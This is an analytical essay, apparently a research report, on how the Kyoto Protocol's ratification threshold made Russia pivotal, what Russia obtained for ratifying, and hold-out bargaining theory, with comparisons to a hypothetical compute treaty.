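The study's shares differ a little from the official ones, partly because it includes Ukraine. Its figures for the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Luxembourg are also about a tenth of the official figures, which looks like a dropped digit. Correcting them would lower the American share by less than one percentage point.

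Russia had the second-largest weight but, as the last column shows, the least power for its weight of any party in the study. The reason becomes clearer if each party decides by tossing a coin, which is equivalent to counting all coalitions equally. On the official shares, if the United States ratifies, the others need 18.9 of their 63.9 points, and they reach this about 86 percent of the time. If the United States refuses, they need 55 points and succeed less than 1 percent of the time. The American decision therefore settles the outcome in about 85 percent of cases.

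Russia's decision determines whether the protocol enters into force in only about 15 percent of cases. If the United States ratifies, the smaller parties usually reach the threshold without Russia, so Russia is decisive in about 28 percent of cases. If the United States refuses, the smaller parties usually fall too far short for Russia to make up the difference, and it is decisive in about 2 percent. When all the parties' figures are scaled to total 100 percent, Russia's share is about 9 percent.

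These results assume that every European government decides separately. Le Tensorer and Merlin also report that treating the European Union (EU) as a single party cuts the American index from 50.8 to 41.4 percent. Lahrach, Le Tensorer and Merlin (2005), in *Who benefits from the US withdrawal of the Kyoto Protocol?*, conclude that Europe's strategy of acting as a block counterbalanced American leadership. The United States loses power in absolute terms as well as relative to the other parties. On the official weights, the chance that its decision settles the outcome falls from about 85 percent to about 67 percent.

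Counting the EU as one party instead of fifteen raises Russia's Banzhaf index on the official shares from 9 percent to roughly 20 percent. The fifteen states that then belonged to the EU held 24.2 percent of the official weight between them. As one party, the EU also has an index of roughly 20 percent, and the United States is again at about 41 percent. Russia's index rises because far fewer combinations of parties can now reach the threshold without it. The United States and the EU can still do so together, but if either stays out, the other will nearly always need Russia. The 20 percent figure is the better measure of Russia's power under Article 25, since all fifteen EU states ratified on the same day.

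### How the American refusal made Russia pivotal

George W. Bush's administration rejected the Protocol in March 2001. Without the United States' 36.1 percent of the weight, the industrialised states still willing to ratify held 63.9 percent. Their slack, meaning their combined share minus the threshold, was 63.9 − 55 = 8.9 points. Any willing state with a larger share than that was pivotal.

Russia, with 17.4 percent, was pivotal by a wide margin. Japan, with 8.5 percent, fell about a third of a point short of being pivotal. The EU as a bloc, with 24.2 percent, was also pivotal and had at least as much ability to stop the treaty as Russia. But European governments wanted the treaty, so they could hardly threaten to withhold their ratifications.

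Australia's refusal to ratify made Japan pivotal. Without Australia's 2.1 percent, the willing states had 61.8 percent, and their slack above the 55 percent threshold fell to 6.8 points, less than Japan's share. Germany's 7.4 percent would also have been pivotal if it had been deciding apart from the rest of the EU. Japan gave up that position by ratifying on 4 June 2002, four days after the EU. Grubb writes in *The Kyoto Protocol* that Australia still intended to meet its Kyoto target. A state can therefore keep its share from counting toward the threshold without rejecting the treaty's obligations. Australia eventually ratified in December 2007.

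Whether Japan was briefly pivotal depended on which emissions table the treaty used. With the shares in Le Tensorer and Merlin's study, slack would have been 10.0 points after the American refusal and 8.0 after Australia's. Japan's share in that data is 7.8 percent, too small to block entry into force either time. Adding only Ukraine's emissions to the official table gives the same result. Russia would have been pivotal in every version.

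The ratification dates show how Russia came to hold the power alone. The shares below come from the official emissions table because the 2010 status table misprints the American and Russian shares.

| Date | Ratifications | Combined share of ratifying states (%) | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland, the fifty-fifth party | 2.5 | 52.5 |
| 31 May 2002 | The fifteen EU states and Slovakia, a day after Norway | 27.4 | 27.6 |
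| 4 June 2002 | Japan | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| End of 2002 | Canada, Poland, New Zealand and several small emitters | 44.1 | 10.9 |
| 9 July 2003 | Switzerland | 44.4 | 10.6 |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.8 | None |

After Switzerland ratified, the only remaining states whose emissions counted toward the 55 percent threshold were the United States, Russia, Australia, Liechtenstein and Monaco. The last three together accounted for about 2.1 percent, and the treaty needed another 10.6 percentage points. Either the United States or Russia could have supplied that alone, but the United States had refused to ratify. The total did not change for sixteen months, until Russia ratified. The treaty entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005.

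### Why a compute threshold would not produce a second Russia

In the eight-holder compute example, if the United States refuses, the treaty cannot enter into force even if every other state ratifies. Slack is −22 points at a threshold of 50 percent, and lower at 67 and 80 percent, so no remaining state is pivotal.

Kyoto could survive an American refusal because its threshold of 55 percent was below the 63.9 percent that the other states held. A compute treaty could survive one only if its threshold were at most 28 percent, the share of compute that the other states hold. If the threshold were 20 percent, those states would have 8 points to spare after an American refusal. China, with 10 percent, could then block the treaty, as Russia could under Kyoto, but a small holder with 3 percent could not block it alone.

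At the higher thresholds under discussion, a state could be in Russia's position only if the United States were willing to ratify. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent, and China and three of the small holders have refused. The United States and the other three small holders have 81 percent, 1 point more than needed, so each of those three is pivotal with only 3 percent of the world's compute. If the threshold is 50 or 67 percent, this can't happen on current shares, since the United States can meet either threshold alone. Kyoto is therefore a useful precedent for the bargaining that might follow an American decision to join a compute treaty, but much less useful for working out how to get a treaty started if the United States stays out.

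### Do power indices describe ratification?

Political scientists had argued over what power indices are good for before anyone applied them to Kyoto. The main critique, which concerned votes in the EU, was *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 1999). Garrett and Tsebelis argued that the indices either ignore members' preferences or include them through methods that give unstable and misleading results. They also argued that the indices cannot represent strategy under the EU's legislative procedures, especially the power to set the agenda. They thought that refining the indices would not fix these problems, and that researchers needed a different kind of game theory, one that models each player's choices.

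The objection about preferences applies fully to Kyoto. Before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any agreement that did not limit developing countries' emissions or that would seriously harm the American economy. McLean and Stone argue in *The Kyoto Protocol* that no feasible treaty could have met both conditions. European negotiators took the resolution for a bargaining tactic, but President Clinton judged that the Senate would not approve the treaty and never submitted it. An index that gives the United States an even chance of ratifying leaves out the Senate's opposition, which was the most important fact known about the treaty's prospects.

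The objection about procedure still applies to Kyoto, because governments had not quite finished the text when they began deciding whether to ratify it. With a finished text, each government would simply have accepted or rejected it, and nobody would have set an agenda. But governments did not settle how far forests and land management would count towards the targets until Marrakesh in 2001, so a state could ask for better terms before it ratified. McLean and Stone report that Russia gained strong bargaining leverage by threatening not to ratify. Neither the Banzhaf index nor Coleman's measures account for such a threat, since they count only who is in a coalition and not the concessions made to bring them in.

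In a second article in the same journal issue, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis argued that if all possible states of the world are assumed to be equally likely, the conclusions depend heavily on how the researcher divides up those states. In the Kyoto studies, for example, treating European ratification as fifteen separate decisions instead of one joint decision changes the list of equally likely cases, which moves the American index by more than nine points. McLean and Stone found from the timing of ratifications that European countries ratified in lockstep. They also found that European governments offered most of the participants particular incentives, such as EU membership for candidate countries. Poland was a candidate when it ratified in December 2002, so it is doubtful that its decision was independent of Europe's either.

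Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, defend the indices and accept that they deliberately ignore preferences. They argue that someone who designs a constitution should not fit the rule to what today's governments want, because governments and their alliances keep changing. The designer needs to know how much power the rule itself gives each member. Felsenthal and Machover describe a member's actual power as this formal power plus whatever current circumstances add, and they regard the formal part as the benchmark for measuring the rest. They would rather build preferences into the existing models than replace them.

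They also say that the critics confused two meanings of power that Coleman had already distinguished. One is influence over whether a proposal passes, which the Banzhaf index measures. The other is a share of a prize that only the winners divide, which the Shapley–Shubik index is meant to measure. On this view, the Banzhaf index assumes no bargaining, so the objection that it mishandles bargaining misunderstands its purpose. The distinction is sound, but Kyoto fits neither meaning well. Entry into force was a public outcome that affected every party, as the first meaning requires, but anything Russia obtained for ratifying went to Russia alone.

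Felsenthal and Machover also reject the usual account of the Shapley–Shubik index, in which members join in random order. They point out that Shapley and Shubik themselves called it "just a convenient conceptual device". The order in which states ratified Kyoto was not random. Most governments that wanted the treaty ratified in 2002, and Russia, which had the most to gain from waiting, was the last large emitter to ratify.

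The fullest defence of the equal-likelihood assumption is a reply to a different critic, the economist Max Albert, who had argued that one could just as well treat every possible number of yes votes as equally likely, instead of every possible division of the voters. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, answer with a case of twenty voters. All twenty can vote yes in only one way, but exactly ten can do so in 184,756 ways, so someone who knows nothing about the voters would be foolish to give the two results the same odds. This is a convincing answer to Albert, but it assumes that the researcher knows who the separate voters are, which was in doubt in Europe's case.

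They say that the theory is mainly for designing rules, though it can also yield predictions. They had warned, for example, that the voting rule in the EU's Treaty of Nice would make it very hard for a Council of 27 members to adopt anything. The Kyoto studies are similar. Le Tensorer and Merlin think that the distribution of power under Article 25 probably made the treaty hard to ratify, and the coin-toss figures also show that an American refusal would make entry into force much harder. But those figures put the chance of entry after a refusal below 1 percent, and the treaty did enter into force. Most of the remaining governments wanted it, so the near-unanimous coalition it required was far more likely than coin tosses suggest.

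The indices reflect Russia's power better once the calculation excludes the United States. Lahrach and colleagues conclude that both Russia and Japan gained formal power from the American withdrawal. Russia's gain is clear on Coleman's measure of the power to prevent action, where it scores exactly 1 because every winning coalition without the United States includes Russia. The calculation requires knowing that the United States was out, but not what Russia wanted. A government could therefore have worked out in April 2001 that Russia would be able to block the treaty.

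The same measure is misleading about Japan. On the official shares, only about a hundred of the tens of millions of winning coalitions leave Japan out, so its score is also almost exactly 1. These coalitions are rare because they have to include nearly every other state. But nearly every other state did ratify in the end, so the rare coalitions were the realistic ones. While Australia was still a possible party, the treaty could have gone ahead without Japan but not without Russia. The slack calculation shows this difference, which the index almost completely hides.

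Felsenthal and Machover offer one way to connect an index with a price. They imagine an outsider who will gain or lose one unit of money depending on whether a proposal passes. The outsider knows the voting rule but nothing about the voters, and can buy a single vote. That vote is worth at most the probability that it will be decisive. At the outset, Russia's ratification would have been worth about 0.15 units on the official shares, or about 0.33 with the EU as one party. After July 2003, a buyer who took the American refusal as final knew that Russia's decision would settle the matter, so should have been willing to pay the whole unit.

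## What did Russia obtain for ratifying Kyoto in 2004?

Russia used its pivotal position to obtain a larger forest allowance in 2001 and, very probably, easier terms for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004. It had already won its most generous concession, an emissions target far above its actual emissions, in 1997, when no state could block the treaty alone. The later gains were worth less than they appeared, because the American withdrawal that made Russia pivotal also destroyed most of the market in which it had hoped to sell its surplus emission allowances, and WTO membership took another eight years.

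### The surplus Russia already had

The Kyoto Protocol capped most industrialised states' average emissions between 2008 and 2012 at a percentage of their 1990 level. The cap was 92 percent for the European Union, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan and 100 for Russia. According to McLean and Stone, Russian emissions fell by 28 percent during the economic transition of the 1990s, so they could grow by almost 39 percent before reaching the cap. The treaty also let states trade emission permits, so Russia could sell any allowance it did not need. This surplus became known as "hot air" because a buyer could use it to emit more although the seller had made no effort to emit less.

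McLean and Stone estimate the Russian surplus under the 1997 terms at 520 megatons of carbon dioxide a year. Such estimates depend on how fast the Russian economy is expected to recover. Löschel and Zhang (2002), in *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation of the Kyoto Protocol*, report that most models put the hot air available in 2010 at between 111 and 374 megatons of carbon. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about Russia and Ukraine. A ton of carbon corresponds to 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, and the forest negotiations used carbon.

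Russia bargained for this target. Henry and Sundstrom (2007) describe in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* how Russia and Ukraine insisted on the 1990 level. Russian delegates also pressed for flexibility for countries in economic transition. But the treaty could have entered into force without Russia as long as the United States joined. McLean and Stone find that more populous countries received easier terms, and suppose that this was because the 55 percent rule would make their participation necessary. That explanation is a guess about the negotiators' motives, and it would apply to any large emitter.

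### The forest credit nearly doubles

In July 2001, four months after the American withdrawal, governments meeting in Bonn agreed that states could count some of the carbon absorbed by managed forests towards their targets, up to a cap set for each country. Russia's cap was 17.63 megatons of carbon a year. In Marrakesh that November, Russia demanded a new cap and got 33 megatons a year.

Almost every other delegation regarded the Bonn terms as settled. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20 October* (2001), a record of the Marrakesh talks, attributes the increase in Russia's cap to "sheer belligerence". The draft decisions suggest that the bargaining went on until the end. UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), dated 9 November, sets the cap at 25 megatons, and the 10 November version, which has the same document number, sets it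 at 33. Both explain the new figure in a footnote as the correction of an error.

Russia did not get everything it asked for. It tried to remove the condition that a state must accept the compliance system before trading permits, but the condition stayed. It also opposed letting one party bring a complaint against another, but lost.

It is unclear how much of the forest credit Russia owed to its pivotal position. The Bulletin reports that Russia, Japan, Australia and Canada all knew the treaty needed them and used this to win concessions. Yet Japan and Canada also received large forest credits at Bonn, and on the official emissions table neither could have blocked the treaty alone. *The evolution of a climate regime* (Babiker, Jacoby and colleagues, 2002) wrongly describes Japan as having an effective veto. Negotiators may have made the same mistake, or they may have worried that several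 states would refuse together.

Babiker and colleagues also offer an explanation for the Bonn credits that has little to do with Russia's power to block the treaty. European governments had opposed forest credits when the United States stood to gain most from them, and they had less reason to resist once it withdrew. This doesn't explain why governments at Marrakesh raised only Russia's cap. The extra 15.4 megatons a year are therefore the clearest example of what Russia obtained by being pivotal.

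### What the credit cost the treaty, and what it was worth to Russia

The Marrakesh increase allowed Russia an additional 77 megatons of carbon, or about 282 megatons of carbon dioxide, from 2008 to 2012. The annual amount equals 0.6 percent of the 1990 emissions of the industrialised states other than the United States. Löschel and Zhang calculate that forest and land credits for all countries lowered the average target of those states from a 4.3 percent cut to a 0.9 percent cut. The Russian increase accounts for less than a fifth of that 3.4-point reduction.

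The Marrakesh increase may have had an even smaller effect on actual emissions. Löschel and Zhang project that, before any credits, the states still in the treaty together had to emit only 32 megatons of carbon a year less than they would have anyway. The credits turned this required cut into a surplus of 54 megatons. Without the Marrakesh increase, the surplus would still have been about 39 megatons, so Russia's extra allowance would have had no buyer. Babiker and colleagues project a smaller surplus and find that the treaty still constrained emissions slightly. In that case, someone could have bought the extra permits and emitted more. A fair estimate of the added emissions is therefore anywhere from zero to the full 282 megatons of carbon dioxide. The American withdrawal did far more damage. Löschel and Zhang's figures imply that it removed 514 megatons of carbon a year in required cuts,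 more than thirty times the Marrakesh increase.

The US withdrawal also removed the largest expected buyer of permits. Babiker and colleagues estimate that with the United States in the treaty, Russia and Ukraine would have earned almost $20 billion a year (in 1995 dollars) from selling permits. After the withdrawal and the new credits, their estimate falls to $0.5 billion under free trade, or $3 billion if the two countries form a cartel and withhold permits to raise the price. Under free trade, they expect a price below $5 per ton of carbon. At that price, the extra forest credit that Russia fought for in Marrakesh was worth less than $77 million a year.

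Russia thus gained its leverage just as the treaty became a poor source of income. In 2002 its deputy economy minister, Mukhamed Tsikanov, complained that the country was "losing economic reasons to ratify" (Buchner and Dall'Olio, 2004, *Russia: The Long Road to Ratification*). Any substantial payment for ratifying would have to come from outside the treaty. Babiker and colleagues had already suggested that governments might offer political favours in exchange for permits, such as support for loans from the International Monetary Fund or strategic energy agreements.

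### Two years of mixed signals

In April 2002, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would soon move forward on the treaty. Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov told the Johannesburg summit in September that Russia would ratify, but the process then stalled. At a climate conference in 2003, Putin said that financial considerations should not decide the matter, and joked that in a warmer climate Russians would spend less on fur coats.

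That December, Putin's chief economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, said Putin had told a meeting that Russia would not ratify the treaty "in its present form". *Russia Isn't Bluffing on Kyoto*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group that opposed the treaty, took the statement at face value. Russia ratified the same text eleven months later.

Illarionov objected that meeting Russia's goal of doubling its GDP in a decade would push emissions past the 1990 level. He claimed that the economy could grow by only 1.25 percent a year until 2012 if emissions were to stay under that ceiling. Economists at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, replied that industry was becoming more efficient. They estimated that Russia would use only 86 percent of its allowance even if GDP doubled by 2012. Scientists were also divided. In a report led by the climatologist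 Yuri Izrael, the Russian Academy of Sciences told Putin that the treaty lacked scientific validity, while more than 250 members of the Academy had signed a petition in favour of it.

Henry and Sundstrom, who interviewed officials and campaigners in Moscow, conclude that these arguments did not bind Putin and that the decision was his alone. His party controlled parliament. The constitution barred him from a third term, so he did not have to worry about re-election, and in a 2003 survey four in five Russians had never heard of the Kyoto Protocol. McLean and Stone agree that parliament was no obstacle. They quote Putin telling a senior deputy of his party in private that Russia would probably have to adopt the treaty some time, but "neither soon, nor quickly".

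### The deal of 21 May 2004

A country that wants to join the WTO must reach a separate agreement with every member that asks for one. The EU, Russia's largest trading partner, objected mainly to the price of natural gas within Russia. Russian industry paid about a quarter of the export price, which the EU regarded as an unfair subsidy. The EU wanted domestic prices to rise to world levels.

Six weeks before Russia and the EU settled, the economist Anders Åslund publicly proposed the exchange they seem to have made. *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe* (Åslund 2004) argued that ratification would cost Russia nothing and that the EU needed it badly, so Russia should offer it along with a promise to raise gas prices by about 20 percent a year for five or six years. Åslund also thought the EU's demand on gas prices was weak, because gas is so expensive to transport that it has no single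 world price, and because Russia maintained that the demand went beyond WTO rules.

On 21 May, at a summit in Moscow, the EU gave up its demand that Russia charge world-level prices for gas. The terms appear in what reads like an official release, reposted on a Dutch political website as *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO (en)* (2004). Russia would raise the price for industrial users from $27–28 per thousand cubic metres to $37–42 by 2006 and $49–57 by 2010. Western Europe was then paying $110, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004), so even the 2010 price would be about half of that. This meant increases of roughly 10 to 13 percent a year, well below what Åslund had suggested as a compromise. The release also described the increases as "in line with Russia's own energy strategy", which means Russia had promised the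 EU what it was already planning to do.

The Economist (2004) called the gas terms a big win for Russia and noted other relaxed deadlines, including 2007 for opening its telecoms market and 2013 for reforming the fees it charged foreign airlines to fly over its territory. Gazprom, the state-dominated gas company, kept its export monopoly. Russia's concessions included an average tariff ceiling of 7.6 percent on industrial goods and access for independent firms to its oil and gas pipelines.

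Putin linked the WTO deal to Kyoto the same day. DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004) quotes him saying that the EU "has met us halfway in talks over the WTO" and reports him saying that this was bound to improve Russia's position on the treaty. He promised to speed up ratification but set no date, saying the timing was up to parliament.

Accounts differ on whether the two sides agreed to an exchange. Neither formally acknowledged one, and EU officials told The Economist that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. Yet that same month Putin's envoy to the EU, Sergei Yastrzhembsky, said that ratification depended on Russia's interests being satisfied in other areas, and named the WTO. In Down To Earth's *Conditional support* (2004), a Moscow bank strategist said that Russia had "clearly traded" its support. In an article reported by RFE/RL that November, the Russian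 political analyst Boris Makarenko claimed that the two sides had agreed in advance to trade the gas demand for ratification.

The most specific account comes from Alexander Golub, an economist at Environmental Defense. He told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU withdrew its demand on gas prices. If he is right, the officials' denial could be literally true, since an American campaign group, not the Russians, would have raised the matter. Some kind of exchange seems very likely.

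It is harder to say how much the EU gave up. If its original demand was serious, the EU let Russian industry go on buying gas in 2010 for $53 to $61 less per thousand cubic metres than Western Europe paid in 2004. If Åslund was right that the demand would not have survived anyway, the EU gave up very little. The Brussels news service Agence Europe said in the headline of *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004) that the EU had failed to get what it wanted on energy but had won faster ratification.

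The gas terms also left Russian emissions higher than world-level prices would have, an effect the treaty's accounts do not include. Higher prices encourage industry to waste less gas, and the release presented the agreed increases as helpful to Kyoto's goals for that reason. McLean and Stone note the irony that world-level prices would have reduced Russian emissions much further than joining the Protocol did. They give no tonnage, but the forgone reduction may have been a larger loss for the climate than the forest credit.

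### Ratification in months, membership in years

Once Putin declared his support, the ministries that had been arguing over the treaty almost unanimously backed it. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved ratification on 22 October 2004 by 334 votes to 73. The upper house followed five days later, and Putin signed the law on 5 November. Russia deposited its ratification with the United Nations on 18 November, and the treaty entered into force on 16 February 2005. According to the environmental group Bellona, Illarionov, still opposed, called ratification a necessary political decision that would damage the national interest.

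Russia waited much longer for its own reward, WTO membership. Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, had thought entry unlikely before 2006, and Russia still needed agreements with the United States, China and others. It also had to return to the EU, and in November 2010 they reached a further understanding on export duties and railway fees. Agence Europe's *Path to WTO accession open* describes this understanding as complementing the 2004 terms. The EU then formally backed Russia's bid for a second time, as The Moscow Times' *EU Backs WTO Accession Bid* (2010) reports. Russia joined on 22 August 2012, more than eight years after the Moscow summit.

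By then the gas terms had also changed. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Russia could keep regulating prices for households but would have to gradually introduce market prices for industry. That sounds closer to the EU's original demand than to the 2004 compromise. Russia had traded its ratification for something the EU could only partly deliver, since the EU controlled only its own consent to Russian membership.

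The table separates what Russia gained from being pivotal from what it would probably have had anyway.

| Date | What Russia obtained | Size | Did it depend on being pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | Emissions ceiling equal to 1990 level | Surplus of about 520 megatons of CO₂ a year | No |
| July 2001, Bonn | Forest credit | 17.63 megatons of carbon a year (65 of CO₂) | Partly, since states that were not pivotal also received credits |
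| November 2001, Marrakesh | Larger forest credit | A further 15.4 megatons of carbon a year (56 of CO₂) | Yes |
| May 2004, Moscow | EU consent to WTO entry without world-level gas prices | Industrial gas at $49–57 by 2010, against $110 in Western Europe in 2004 | Very probably, but the EU might have had to give way in any case |

McLean and Stone's statistics suggest the same division. They modelled how generous each industrialised state's allowance was, given its population, economy, emissions, land area and communist past. Under the 1997 terms, Russia's allowance was 368 megatons of carbon dioxide a year larger than these factors would predict. After Marrakesh, it was 394 megatons larger. On this measure, more than nine-tenths of Russia's special treatment came before it was pivotal. The model includes only 35 countries, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the proportion is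 so lopsided that the conclusion probably holds.

### Did better terms speed up ratification?

Russia's case looks like what political scientists call a two-level game, in which a government bargains abroad while considering whether its own parliament will approve the result. The government can use the risk that parliament will reject the deal to demand better terms. McLean and Stone tested whether Kyoto as a whole worked this way. If it did, states that were expected to have trouble ratifying should have received easier emission limits, and states with easier limits should have ratified sooner.

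They measured each state's terms as the gap between its allowance and a forecast of its emissions. They then used duration models, which estimate how likely a state that has not yet ratified is to do so at a given time. A more generous allowance made no detectable difference to that likelihood, either among all countries or among the industrialised ones, under both the 1997 terms and those agreed at Marrakesh. In regressions covering 133 countries, a state's expected speed of ratification did not predict the terms it received.

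A state's relationship with the EU did matter. At any given moment, among industrialised states that had not yet ratified, EU members were about 36 times as likely to do so, and candidates about 22 times as likely, as states that were neither. These ratios are very rough because only nine of the 36 industrialised states were neither members nor candidates. In the regressions on 35 industrialised states, candidates also accepted terms 250 to 300 megatons of carbon dioxide a year tighter than other factors would predict.

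Poland, like Russia, had a surplus of emission allowances, and the Marrakesh Accords raised its ceiling to 17.4 percent above its 1990 emissions. But it was in no position to refuse ratification, because it wanted to join the EU, which required candidates to ratify the environmental treaties the EU belonged to. After Poland ratified, the European Commission refused to approve its plan for distributing emission allowances until Poland cut the total by 16.5 percent.

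The statistical result is not evidence against Russia having traded its ratification for concessions. McLean and Stone's duration data end in 2003, so Russia appears in them only as a state that had not ratified. Their measure of terms covers emission allowances but not trade concessions. Nobody had much reason to offer concessions to most of the other states in the sample, because the treaty could enter into force without them, so an average across the sample reveals little about the one state that could hold out for concessions.

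McLean and Stone chose Russia for a case study because it seemed not to fit their regression results. They concluded that it was a rare case of a state clearly using ratification as a bargaining chip, and that the EU made concessions in return. For Russia, the case study is much better evidence than the regressions.

### Self-interest, image or a price?

Some accounts hold that Russia had good reasons to ratify without any payment. The treaty required no cuts from Russia and offered foreign money for modernising old factories and power stations. Gazprom and the state electricity company favoured ratification, although the oil company Yukos and the mining company Norilsk Nickel did not. But the sums were small for a major oil exporter. By 2004, one estimate put Russia's likely income from permits at $150 million to $2 billion a year. Viktor Danilov-Danilian, a former head of the state ecology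 committee, said the authorities had no interest in such money.

Other accounts emphasise Russia's image. European leaders raised Kyoto with Putin constantly, and in September 2003 the French president, Jacques Chirac, told him that ratifying would give Russia's partnership with Europe more legitimacy. Shortly before ratification, the economy minister, German Gref, described it as mainly a symbolic gesture. A deputy chairman of the Duma's ecology committee thought that Putin's main motive was to avoid drifting away from Europe. Henry and Sundstrom give image considerable weight, but argue that if Putin had cared mostly about looking like a good partner, he would have ratified much earlier, as his government had promised in Johannesburg.

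The same objection applies to economic self-interest, which was at least as strong in 2002 as in 2004. Both motives help to explain why Russia was willing to ratify, but not why it waited two years and then acted within six months of the Moscow summit. Henry and Sundstrom attribute ratification to a combination of image and a side payment, the EU's support for Russia's WTO accession. They suggest that Putin was also waiting for better evidence about the treaty's costs. This is possible, but the official advice was not becoming more favourable. The Academy of Sciences advised against ratification only days before the summit, and a former official told Henry and Sundstrom that opinion in the energy ministry had turned against the treaty just before Putin decided to ratify it.

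An EU concession therefore best explains the timing of Russia's ratification, but Russia might have ratified eventually without one. Putin's private remark suggests that he expected to give in at some point, and since the treaty placed so little burden on Russia, a modest offer could be enough. The EU's offer probably brought ratification forward.

What Russia obtained for ratifying did not make it very enthusiastic about the treaty. Russian companies were quick to look for money, and in June 2005 Denmark agreed to invest 20 million euros in two Russian power plants in return for emission credits. The government was slower. It submitted its first full emissions inventory only in early 2007, the last industrialised state in the treaty's system to do so. According to a UNFCCC document, the 108 investment projects that its economy ministry approved under the treaty date from 2010 to 2012, the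 last three years covered by Russia's target.

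## When can a pivotal state charge a price for ratifying?

A pivotal state can demand something in return for ratifying when the other states would gain more from the treaty than it would lose by ratifying, no other state can take its place, and the others believe it might refuse. It can ask for money, for softer treaty terms or, as Russia probably did in 2004, for a favour on an unrelated matter. If the treaty's compute threshold is above 28 percent, no combination of states could replace the United States, but at 80 percent, any three small holders could replace China.

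### How hold-out bargaining works

Economists call this behaviour hold-out and have studied it mostly in land deals. A developer needs several adjoining plots, and one owner delays selling, hoping for a larger share of the profit. Sarkar and Gupta (2022), in *Bargaining for Assembly*, call a seller critical if every workable combination of plots includes that seller's plot. A veto holder is in the same position under a treaty, and so is a pivotal ratifier once the other states have decided.

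Suppose the willing states would together gain 100 from the treaty and the one pivotal state would gain 10. These gains are measured against having no treaty, after subtracting any losses from ratifying, so a failed treaty is worth zero to both sides. If the pivotal state ratifies without payment, it gets 10. If it holds out, the others would pay up to 100 to save the treaty. Any payment below 100 would leave both sides better off than no treaty, so they bargain over the amount.

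If the two sides split the total gain of 110 equally, each gets 55. The pivotal state already gains 10 from the treaty itself, so the other side pays it 45.

Equal division is an assumption with some support in theory. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which Sarkar and Gupta extend, two sides take turns making offers, and a gain one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same gain now. The first side offers the other a share of δ ÷ (1 + δ), and the other accepts at once. That share is 47 percent when δ is 0.9, and it approaches half as δ approaches 1. The result requires both sides to be equally patient and each to know what the deal is worth to the other, which governments seldom know.

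If V is what the treaty is worth to the willing states and b is what it is worth to the pivotal state, equal division gives

payment = (V − b) ÷ 2.

The payment rises when the treaty matters more to the others and when the pivotal state loses more by ratifying. If ratifying would leave that state 20 worse off, b is −20 and the payment rises to 60, 20 of which only offsets the loss. If it would lose more than 100, no price is acceptable to both sides. Because a pivotal state receives more when it gains less from the treaty, it has a reason to appear reluctant even when it is not.

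If two pivotal states would each gain 10 from the treaty and the willing states, bargaining as one party, would gain 100, the three parties split the total of 120 equally and each ends up with 40. Each pivotal state therefore receives a payment of 30 on top of its own gain of 10. In general, each of n pivotal states receives (V − b) ÷ (n + 1), where V is the willing states' gain and b is each pivotal state's own gain. With nine pivotal states, each would receive only 9, but the willing states would keep just 19 of their 100.

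These figures assume that everyone settles at the same time. Suppose instead that the willing states pay the first pivotal state irrevocably before they bargain with the second. The second is then the only obstacle, so it receives 45. Because the willing states foresee this, the treaty is worth only 55 to them when they bargain with the first state, and equal division gives that state 22.5, half of what the second receives. One remedy is to make every payment due only when the treaty enters into force. Equal division then gives each state 30, whichever settles first.

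Harder bargaining could leave the willing states with much less than 40. Sarkar and Gupta cite a result that a buyer who needs every plot and faces at least two sellers can keep no more than (1 − δ) ÷ (1 + δ) of the total gain. When δ is 0.9, that is about 5 percent, compared with the third the willing states keep under equal division.

Laboratory evidence suggests that hold-out causes delay more often than failure. In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) had groups bargain over exchanges that needed everyone's agreement. Hold-out was common in all six versions of the game. People opened more aggressively when they had several rounds to bargain in, and less aggressively when delay cost them something, but with several rounds nearly all the exchanges eventually took place. The Kyoto Protocol likewise took effect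 after a long wait for Russia to ratify, although negotiations between governments can fail in more ways than a laboratory game can.

### When another state can fill the gap

Now suppose that ratification by either of two states would meet the threshold, and that each would gain 10 from the treaty. If the first asks for 45, the willing states can go to the second, which would rather ratify for 44 than let the first collect the payment. The first can then offer to ratify for 43. Each state has reason to keep undercutting the other until the price reaches zero, because it would gain 10 from the treaty even if it ratified without payment.

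Sarkar and Gupta work out exactly when a buyer can take the whole gain in this way. If the players are patient enough, it can happen within two rounds of bargaining, but only when there is no critical seller and at least two combinations of sellers tie for the cheapest. The tie matters because an expensive substitute only partly protects the buyer. If one state could ratify at no cost and its only replacement would need 20 to cover its losses, the first could charge almost 20, but not 45, however much the treaty was worth to the others.

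States that could replace each other also stop competing if they act together. Sarkar and Gupta note that a buyer of land may no longer get the whole gain once sellers can form coalitions, even if they all value their plots equally. Two states that agreed to ratify only together would be as hard to replace as a single pivotal state.

### Making a refusal believable

A state that would benefit from the treaty loses that benefit if it never ratifies, so the others may doubt its threat to refuse permanently and reject its demands. It can instead threaten to delay, as Russia did, or persuade them that it is unable to accept the current terms.

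A pivotal state usually wins concessions by pointing to opposition at home. McLean and Stone trace the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work, which Robert Putnam later developed into the theory of two-level games. In an early example, at the 1978 Bonn summit, West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt cited domestic constraints to win concessions from the United States on energy and from Britain on trade. In return, he agreed to a modest increase in government spending and tax relief, which he privately favoured.

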